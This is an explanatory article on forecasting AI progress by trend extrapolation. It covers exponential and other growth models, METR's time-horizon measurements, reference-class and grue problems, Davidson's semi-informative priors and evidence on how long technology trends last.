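# Extrapolating AI progress: the debate over exponential and other trend models of AI capability

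## What is a trend model of AI capability?

A trend model of AI capability is a curve that a forecaster fits to past measurements of what AI systems can do. Trend extrapolation means extending that curve past the last measurement to estimate when AI will reach a given level of capability, or what level it will reach by a given date. The forecaster doesn't need a theory of how AI works, only a series of measurements and a choice of curve.

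Some measures of AI capability have risen for years along what looks like a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale. One side of the debate holds that when a trend has lasted through several generations of AI systems, the sensible default is to extend it. The other side thinks past steadiness is weak evidence about the future. Some on this side argue that nothing like this growth has happened before, others that exponential growth always ends, or that the line is straight only because of how somebody chose to measure capability. Most people on both sides accept the data but disagree about which curve the data follow. Two curves that nearly match over the past can be very far apart a few years later.

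### Five growth models

Write y for the quantity, y₀ for its value at the start and t for the years since then. Linear growth adds the same amount every year:

y = y₀ + a·t

Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year. If d is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, then

y = y₀ · 2^(t/d)

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time is constant. If it takes a year to grow from 1 to 2, it also takes a year to grow from 1,000 to 2,000.

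Growth is superexponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking. Many formulas do this, and one of the simplest adds a squared term to the exponent:

y = y₀ · 2^(b·t + c·t²), with c greater than zero

This curve eventually outruns every exponential, but it still has a finite value on every date. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth that does not:

y = y₀ / (1 − t/T)^k

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Using the model doesn't require believing that the quantity will become infinite. In practice, a good hyperbolic fit means that the quantity must stop following the curve before T.

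The logistic curve, also known as an S-curve or sigmoid, has a ceiling K:

y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) · e^(−r·t))

Here e is the constant 2.718… and r determines how fast y grows. The curve is nearly exponential while y is far below the ceiling, K. It is steepest at its inflection point, where y is half of K, and then levels off.

Suppose a measure of capability is 1 today and 2 a year from now. All five models can fit both points exactly. In the table, the superexponential curve has b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100. For the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes a sixth less time than the one before, so T is six years and k is about 3.8.

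| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.96 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.7 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 37 | 65 |
| 5 | 6 | 25 | 32 | 128 | 909 |
| 6 | 7 | 41 | 64 | 512 | infinite |

At year 2, the logistic and exponential values differ by one per cent, which is too little for any existing measure of AI capability to detect. The superexponential and hyperbolic values are almost as close to each other. By year 6, the forecast depends on which curve is chosen.

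### Logarithmic scales

An ordinary axis gives equal distances to equal differences, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 63 to 64. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios. On it, 1 to 2 takes up as much room as 32 to 64, because both steps are doublings. The logarithm to base 2 is just a count of doublings: log₂ 8 is 3, since three doublings lead from 1 to 8. Taking that logarithm on both sides of the exponential formula gives

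log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

A "linear fit" to the logarithm of a quantity is an exponential model of the quantity itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, calls its best-known projection "a linear extrapolation", but the line is fitted to logarithms. The projection therefore multiplies the number of minutes by a fixed factor each year, though a newcomer could easily take "linear" to mean that it adds a fixed number.

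The other models curve on a logarithmic axis. The linear model gradually flattens. Superexponential models bend upward, and the hyperbolic one approaches a vertical line at T. The logistic model is nearly straight until it nears its ceiling, then flattens. Much of the argument about AI trends is about whether a line that has been straight on such a graph will stay straight, and if not, which way it will bend.

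### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend line of this kind comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by a METR team (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted a single scale that could measure both GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, and the models of 2025, which could operate a computer. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, don't cover such a wide range well, because models go from near zero to near full marks on them too quickly. The team therefore graded problems by how long they take a person.

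They assembled about 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single-step actions that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, ranged from one minute to around 30 hours and covered software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took one minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. The last seven were machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, which the team rated at eight hours each. A program scored every task.

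The team added the one-step tasks late in the project to extend the data back to 2019. An exploratory version of the study had used only the longer tasks, on which models older than GPT-4 score zero, so it had just two years of data and very wide error bars. The team finished writing the one-step tasks before seeing how any AI did on them.

People then did the tasks while being timed. METR's staff did the short ones, and for the rest the team used skilled professionals with an average of about five years of experience. The more than 800 timed attempts totaled 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (their average on a logarithmic scale). The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

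Thirteen AI models attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, success meant reaching a threshold that represented human performance. The time humans took to complete a task predicted well how difficult it was for the models. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, it accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks.

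To get from success rates to a single number per model, the team used logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes humans, and h and β are numbers that the team estimated separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model has an even chance of completing a task of length h. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. In general, a time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. The number β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer.

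For example, the best model in the original study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Because the fitted curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, these two numbers imply a success rate of about 20% on tasks of just under four hours.

The S-shape in this formula describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It is unrelated to logistic growth and involves no assumption that horizons will level off over the years.

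METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its measurements, explains that a time horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Readers often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work on its own, but AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

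One horizon per model is not yet a trend. For that, Kwa and colleagues ran a second regression, an ordinary straight-line fit of the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date:

log h = α + γ · (release date)

The slope γ gives the doubling time. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 212 days, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The team calculated this interval by repeating the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of its task families, tasks and runs. At this rate, the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year, with an interval of 2.8 to 4.4.

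Two checks in the study test how robust that slope is. Using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onward gave a doubling time of 191 days, so the line fitted to recent models, extended backward, fits the older ones fairly well. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled every 213 days, and the two series are parallel lines on a logarithmic axis. Requiring more reliability lowered the line without changing its slope, as happens whenever an error or a change of standard multiplies every value by the same factor.

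The slope is also known more precisely than any single point on the line. METR puts the historical error on one model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, but much of this error is common to all the models, since a batch of tasks that is easy for AI raises every horizon. The data are therefore much better suited to estimating a growth rate from horizons that range from seconds to an hour than to comparing two models whose horizons are 10 or 20 per cent apart.

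In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's revision with 228 tasks, put the late-2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### What a good fit is worth

People who defend the METR line often point to how closely AI models follow it. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a fitted line accounts for, which equals 1 when every point lies on the line. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for the exponential fit, with the figure depending on the data and method. This means that release date alone accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

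The good fit of a straight line on a log scale is informative because the fit would have been poor if progress had come in a few huge jumps with long flat stretches between them. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the same horizons poorly.

Still, a high R² is easier to get than it looks, partly because the data cover such a wide range. The horizon doubled roughly ten times between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If horizons are spread evenly over ten doublings, R² will be 0.98 even when individual models are typically off the line by a factor of 1.3, and 0.96 when they are typically off by a factor of 1.5.

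A high R² also does little to distinguish an exponential from similar curves. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the superexponential values in the table above, for years 0 to 6, has an R² of 0.987, even though the doubling time falls from 1.1 years to less than half a year. The same fit to the logistic values has an R² of 0.996, even though year 6 is only half a year before that curve's inflection point. Neither series contains noise, so these small shortfalls from 1 are due entirely to the curves not being exponential.

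Kwa and colleagues kept the straight line because they had only 11 frontier models and thought a curve with more parameters would probably overfit, meaning that it would follow accidents in the data. This is a good reason to report the simpler model, but a much weaker reason to trust its predictions five years out.

R² also measures fit only to the points already on the graph. Release date stands in for everything that grew over the same period, such as computing power, spending and the stock of research ideas, since the date itself does not make a model more capable. A close fit does not show whether all of these will keep growing or whether any of them will run short.

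### Two other measures

Forecasters also extrapolate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The size of an ECI point, like that of an IQ point, depends on modelling assumptions, so a straight-line rise in the ECI does not necessarily mean that anything is growing exponentially.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Since no model can predict text perfectly, the loss falls toward a floor, and forecasters ask how fast it is falling rather than how often it doubles, as they would for a time horizon.

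## What counts as a previous instance of the trend?

People often respond to graphs like METR's by saying that nothing like this has happened before, so nobody can know whether the trend will continue. This can mean three different things, each of which supports a different objection.

They may mean that the record is short. METR based its original line on only 11 models, which is a reason to distrust the exact slope and, even more, any claim that the line has started to bend. But if the claim is that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, each of the ten or so doublings in the original data is an earlier instance of the trend. The objection also gets weaker as METR measures more models.

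People who say the trend has no previous instance may mean that no other technology has grown like this. More points on METR's graph don't answer that objection, since they all come from the same trend. Without comparable cases, a forecaster can't say how long growth of this kind usually lasts. Base rates from other technologies help only if those technologies are similar enough to AI.

People who say the trend has no previous instance may mean that AI has never reached the target, which is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. No series has yet reached that point, so nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to it. This is a reason to doubt what people conclude from the trend, but not a reason to think the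 trend will stop.

The meaning of "previous instance" can easily shift within an argument. Every new high in a growing series is unprecedented. In March 2025, for example, no AI had ever had a five-hour time horizon, but a model released later that year did. So although it may sound like one, the statement "There has never been a human-level AI, so you can't extrapolate to one" is not in itself an objection to the curve.

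### The reference class problem

A forecaster looking for earlier instances has to decide what counts as similar. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the same event can belong to several classes, and its probability can depend on which one we use. Suppose we want the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Women of 60, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for people who equate probability with frequency, because they need a group in which to count. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of it too. These include the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief, so forecasters still face the problem when they call a forecast a judgement.

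METR's trend line also belongs to many classes. It is a steady trend in computing, a series of scores on a set of test problems, and a case of exponential growth, like bacteria in a dish. People who point out that all exponential growth ends are using the last class, which is the widest. They are right that it ends, but the class includes growth that lasted for hours and growth that lasted for generations, so it is almost no help in predicting when this case will end.

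When an event has no close precedent, the choice of reference class can greatly change the estimate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. One class, the arrival of a much more intelligent species such as humans, gave a weighted average of 6.7%, based on how many other species then died out. Another, known threats to humanity such as asteroids and supernovas, gave about 0.005%. The overall estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined and interpreted.

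Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side just answers the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results still shows what range is reasonable, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low number depends on. The last point seems the strongest. The averages depend on weights that Freitas-Groff set partly by intuition, but anyone can see that the high numbers come from what humans did to other animals.

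### Grue

Even if forecasters ignored other technologies and used only the series itself, more than one continuation would fit the data. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if somebody examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. This evidence fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue equally well, but an emerald first examined after t would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

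The same trick works on METR's line. A curve that doubles every seven months until the end of 2027 and then stays flat fits every time horizon METR has measured exactly as well as the plain exponential does, although the two will differ by a factor of about 11 by the end of 2029. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grue is one case of the more general fact that many different curves pass through any finite set of data points.

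"Grue" has a date in its definition and "green" doesn't, but Goodman showed that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if somebody examines the thing before t, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if somebody examines it before t and bleen otherwise, so the date would be in the definition of "green". Goodman's solution was to prefer the better-established word, which is "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people reason, but it doesn't help much with AI, because forecasters have long used both exponential and logistic curves.

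Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, is less impressed by the riddle. The problem that a pattern can continue in many ways predates Goodman. The riddle added the claim that green and grue are perfectly symmetric, which would make any evidence for green equally evidence for grue. Norton replies that in ordinary cases some facts break the symmetry. For example, emeralds get their colour from their chemistry, which has nothing to do with when anyone looks at them. A forecast that AI progress will plateau at the end of 2027 becomes serious once somebody gives a reason for it, such as the money for larger data centres running out then. A forecast of continued doubling also needs some reason to think that whatever has driven the doubling will persist.

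People do make grue-like forecasts in earnest. *The Guardian vs. Induction* (2014) discusses graphs in the Guardian newspaper that warned of a coming catastrophe and whose accuracy up to the present was supposed to support that warning. The essay responds with a spoof graph about bears in Britain, which also matches the record perfectly until now and then predicts disaster. Past accuracy doesn't support either warning, because it only required continuing the existing trend, which is easy, whereas the predicted catastrophe departs from that trend. By the same reasoning, somebody who predicts that AI progress will stall next year can't cite their curve's fit to past data as evidence for the stall.

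However, it is not obvious what counts as continuing the trend. Adding the same number of minutes each year and multiplying by the same factor could both count. METR's data rule out the first but are consistent with many nearly exponential curves. Forecasters usually choose among these as Kwa and colleagues did, by preferring the curve with fewer adjustable parameters. This preference excludes the plateau at the end of 2027, because its date is an extra parameter, but forecasters bring the preference to the data rather than derive it from them.

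### Hanson and Yudkowsky on testing abstractions

If forecasters need outside knowledge to choose between possible continuations of a trend, they have to decide which knowledge to trust. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, as part of a debate over whether AI that improves AI could cause a sudden jump in progress.

Hanson complained that theories about the future are far too easy to invent. His rule was "test near, apply far", meaning that a forecaster should take ideas that many researchers have spent decades checking against observable cases and apply them to the distant case. He used theories of economic growth and the record of earlier accelerations in the world economy. He thought Yudkowsky was asking people to believe new, untested ideas.

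Yudkowsky replied, first, that past data often fit several explanations equally well. His example was Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Computing power might simply grow with calendar time. It might depend on spending on factories and research, with diminishing returns offset by exponential growth in that spending. Or it might depend on the efforts of human researchers, who think at a certain speed. All three explanations fit the past because time and spending rose together while the speed of human brains stayed the same, but they lead to different predictions if any of that changes.

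The second reply was that AI would change the trend. Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law would have kept to the same timetable if, from 1970, a computer could have run the equivalent of a human researcher in real time, and the people designing chips had been running on the newest chips ever since. A reader compared this to the economist Steven Landsburg's point about American football, where a team gets four attempts to advance the ball. Statistics about third attempts are a poor guide to what teams would do on the third attempt if the league abolished the fourth.

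Hanson pointed to his paper on growth with machine intelligence, which used one of the simplest standard models. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it treated machines as an ever cheaper supply of labour and left out minds that think faster than humans. Hanson answered that simple growth models combine everything about labour, including how fast people think, into one quantity, though he agreed it would be reasonable to treat researchers' speed separately. He had never ruled out a huge rise in productivity in a model made of well-tested parts.

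Hanson's rule is useful against theories that have never been tested against data. But several theories can fit the nearby cases and still give different predictions for distant ones, as the three readings of Moore's law do. Yudkowsky also asked how many new assumptions turn a tested theory into an untested one, since Hanson's model had added some. Hanson said that there was no sharp line, and that a forecaster's confidence should depend on how well tested the ideas are and how far the new case is from those they were tested on. This seems right, but it helps a forecaster decide how confident to be much more than which curve to draw.

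Yudkowsky's strongest point is that human researchers have always thought at about the same speed, so no past series can show what happens when that speed goes up. That doesn't mean the effect would be large. He reasoned that if chips become a hundred times faster, the same researchers could run a hundred times faster, so the effect must be at least as strong as speeding up time by that factor. This is true only if research consists entirely of thinking. Factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, however fast the researchers think.

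When Yudkowsky did appeal to a familiar case, he had little evidence. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and he took this as a sign that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on intelligence. Hanson thought a single factor of four was far from enough to show that.

Critics also complain more broadly that arguments like Yudkowsky's use "AI is different" to reject every base rate. Defenders, they say, answer any historical comparison by claiming that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around whatever limit applied in the past, and they dismiss evidence from current AI because the claim is about future systems. Critics think this is how well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk from AI at 1% or at 50%.

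The complaint is fair when people don't say what is different, but it has less force when they name a variable, explain why it stayed fixed in the earlier cases and predict what should happen when it changes. For example, if AI speeds up AI research, progress should quicken as AI does more of that research, and researchers could check this against a series like METR's. The complaint also applies to some critics of trend extrapolation. Someone who thinks AI is too unlike earlier technologies for their long steady trends to be relevant can't cite those technologies as evidence that AI progress will soon slow.

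### What happens at a given height

A forecaster could get the whole curve right and still not know what will happen. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI, answer readers' questions on their website, If Anyone Builds It. One answer, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But people mostly want to know what the world will be like when the line reaches a certain height. The answer's example is perplexity, a measure closely related to pretraining loss. Anyone can extend the perplexity line, but nobody could have said in advance which perplexity would correspond to which standard of chess, and nobody knows the value at which an AI could kill everyone.

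Forecasts in other fields have gone wrong in this way. *Generalizing from One Trend* cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because the population was growing so fast. The population grew by even more than Ehrlich had thought would bring disaster, but food production grew too, and the average person ended up eating more. Ehrlich was right about the trend but wrong about its consequences. In the essay's other main example, the extrapolation itself failed. The book *Dow 36,000* projected enormous further gains for the stock market in 1999, shortly before the dot-com bubble burst. Neither case shows that experts do better without trends. One reader of the essay points out that simple trend projection beat the pundits in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political and economic forecasts.

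One example from AI forecasting is the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 guess that a computer performing 10 trillion calculations per second might be able to do the whole job of a human brain. Yudkowsky criticized Moravec for spending a long time on how much computing the brain does, and much less on whether an AI would need the same amount or whether the first supercomputer of that size was the right milestone. A machine is a much better substitute for a worker at a thousand dollars than at ten million, so the same trend in computing power can give dates decades apart, depending on which price the forecaster uses.

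METR's time horizon partly answers the objection, because each value on its graph has a plain meaning. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, so a 170-hour horizon would mean that an AI has a 50% chance of completing test tasks that take a skilled person a month. But the graph doesn't show what a company or a government could do with such an AI.

### A prior for something that has never happened

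Davidson, at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked out a way to put a probability on AGI without using any trend in what AI can do. The method treats each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, as a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success.

If every trial so far has failed, estimating the chance of success from the share of past successes gives zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule that avoids this, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials. After n real failures there is one success in n + 2 trials, so the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

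For AGI, this rule is much too optimistic at the start. It implies that people in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is one month instead of one year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

Davidson therefore replaces the initial 1/2 with a probability, p, that the forecaster has to choose. One can think of this as starting with 1/p imaginary trials, of which exactly one succeeded. After n real failures there are n + 1/p trials in all, still with one success, which gives

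chance on the next trial = 1/(n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the special case where p is 1/2. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because the choice of p uses a little knowledge about how hard such projects usually are. A prior is a probability held before considering further evidence.

Suppose that the 70 years of research from 1956 to 2026 count as 70 failures. The table shows the chance of success in the following year and over the following ten years. The chance of ten more failures is (n + 1/p − 1)/(n + 1/p + 9), and the ten-year figure is 1 minus that chance.

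| Chance on the first trial (p) | Next year, after 70 failures | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72, or 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170, or 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370, or 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070, or 0.1% | 0.9% |

Seventy failures divide Laplace's initial estimate by 36, but they only lower an estimate that began at 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who never expected quick success learns little from decades without it, so the long history of failed attempts is a weak argument that AGI is still far off. To arrive at a very low probability, one has to start with a very low initial estimate.

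Choosing p raises the reference class problem again. Davidson's reference classes included ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. These suggested a p between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate, though Davidson considered all of the arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, stresses how much the conclusions depend on the choice of reference classes. One reader of the guide called the method useless, arguing that AGI research has no clear first trial that could have a sensible probability. Davidson argues that nobody has to take the trials literally, because the formula is also a way of spreading belief over how much effort AGI will require, and that other reasonable ways of spreading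 it give similar answers.

Trials can also be defined by growth in research inputs instead of calendar years. Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so each calendar year contained many trials. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power. Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

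Growth in the inputs to AI research can therefore affect the answer, but progress in AI capabilities short of AGI can't, because the only result the formula takes into account is whether AGI has been developed. Suppose that in one history the best AI of 2026 is no better than GPT-2, while in another the time horizon has doubled every few months since 2019. With calendar years as trials and p at 1/300, both histories have 70 failures and get 1/370. After another year without AGI, both drop to 1/371, even if AI in the second history has improved enormously in the meantime.

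Davidson left this evidence out on purpose and accepts that some people will consider it the most important evidence. When forecasters can measure how far a project has come toward its goal, such as a target number of transistors on a chip, Davidson recommends extrapolating the rate of progress instead. Doing that for AGI would require knowing what level on the trend line counts as AGI. A forecaster who doesn't know can still start from the prior and adjust it up or down. In 2021, Davidson thought AI was so far from AGI that one might rule out AGI before 2025, and doing so lowered the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Someone who sees the later rise in time horizons as progress toward AGI would adjust upward, but the formula doesn't determine by how much.

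## How long have steady trends in other technologies lasted?

Other technologies are the obvious source of precedents for a trend like METR's, though choosing them already takes a side on the reference class problem. Some of their trends have lasted for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, from about $1,910 to $0.82 in 2013 dollars. In 2025 the cost of building large solar plants fell for the 15th year, according to Kizhakedath (2026) in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*.

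One famous success doesn't show how often such trends continue, so researchers have collected data on dozens of technologies and checked how accurate extrapolations would have been.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The series covered between 10 and 39 years. The team compared six formulas for predicting cost, of which two matter most here. In its general form, Moore's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

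cost = B · e^(−a·t)

Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, replaces time with x, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B · x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. People often explain this as learning by doing.

The team tested the formulas by hindcasting. They pretended to be in some past year, fitted each formula to the data up to then, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting past data.

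Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues also found that steady exponential improvement was common outside computing, including in beer production, where it was slower. Bill Gates had called such improvement rare and said that computing had spoiled people. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but made such large forecasting errors that the team dropped it from the comparison. This supports METR's decision to keep a curve with few parameters. Among the remaining formulas, errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

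The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(g·t), substituting it into Wright's law gives Moore's law with a = w·g, so no amount of such data can show whether time or production is responsible. Their predictions differ only if production growth speeds up or slows down. Wright's law then predicts that the fall in cost will do the same, while Moore's law predicts no change. The database had too few such cases to distinguish the two laws. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

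AI has the same problem, because the computing power used to train models has also grown exponentially. A forecaster who extends METR's trend line by date is in effect using Moore's law. A forecaster using Wright's law would expect the trend to slow if growth in investment slowed.

### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

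yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. The shocks average zero and have standard deviation K, the technology's yearly volatility. These shocks are permanent, unlike the scatter around an ordinary regression line. After a bad year, the forecast starts from the new, worse position and continues at the usual rate, without catching up.

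After τ more years, the true value will be

yₜ + μτ + (the sum of τ new shocks)

The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it by averaging the last m yearly changes. Call the estimate μ̂. The forecast is yₜ + μ̂τ, so the error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ new shocks)

If the shocks are independent, their variances add. The sum of τ new shocks has variance τK². An average of m past changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other too, so the variance of the whole error is

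K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future luck, good or bad, which more data can't remove. The τ²/m term comes from measuring the rate of progress imprecisely. It grows with the square of how far ahead the forecast looks, and exceeds the τ term once that distance is longer than the period the data covers.

METR's original trend line covered about six years, from 2019 to early 2025. For a five-year forecast from that record (m = 6, τ = 5), the variance is K²(5 + 25/6), or 9.2K², and the typical error, its square root, is 3.0K. A forecaster who knew the true rate would have a variance of 5K² and a typical error of 2.2K. The short record therefore makes the typical error about 35% larger. The increase is much greater for longer forecasts, as this table of typical errors in units of K shows.

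| Years ahead (τ) | 6 years of data | 15 years | 30 years | True rate known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

Farmer and Lafond then tried the method on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead from very short stretches of data. The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The likely reason is that a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. With the correlation between years that best matched the data, the typical error for m = 6 and τ = 5 rises from 3.0K to 3.9K.

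K varies by technology, and technologies that improve faster are also more erratic. On average, K was about three-quarters of a technology's yearly improvement on the log scale, so an error of 3.9K equals roughly three years of ordinary progress. If AI is about as erratic as these technologies, someone who extends six years of data by five years should expect the forecast to be about three years ahead or behind. METR's published confidence interval covers only the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, so it doesn't include this kind of error.

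Two other results favour extrapolation. Forecasts kept improving as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test properly, which suggests that rates of progress were stable enough for old data to stay useful. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear tendency to be too optimistic. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had long enough records to test this.

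Neither study measured how long trends last. Many of the chemical series stop around 1972 only because they come from a book published that year. Nagy and colleagues warn that a constant rate of improvement may hold only over short periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long ones.

### Sudden jumps

Progress can also break a trend by jumping ahead of it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for such jumps in other technologies for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump by how many extra years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, the same rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump counted as a 95-year discontinuity.

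The group studied 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, in 20 of the trends. Only 14 jumps, in 12 trends, equaled at least a century of progress and also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events produced those 14 jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain such a jump, so the share that did (12 of 38, or 32%) isn't the chance that an ordinary trend contains one. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a rougher check of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big discontinuities. Its author guessed that about four of those would meet the stricter standard, but said even that might be too many.

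The number of jumps counted also depends on which curve one expects progress to follow. Measured against linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped by more than ten years' progress eleven times between 1637 and 1876. A hyperbolic curve fits the same ships with no jumps of that size.

The survey included two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, and found no jump of ten years' progress in either. The image-recognition case is weak evidence because the contest had only two years of results before AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom, won in 2012. The survey also counted only upward jumps, so it can help assess the risk that a forecast is too low, but not how often progress stalls.

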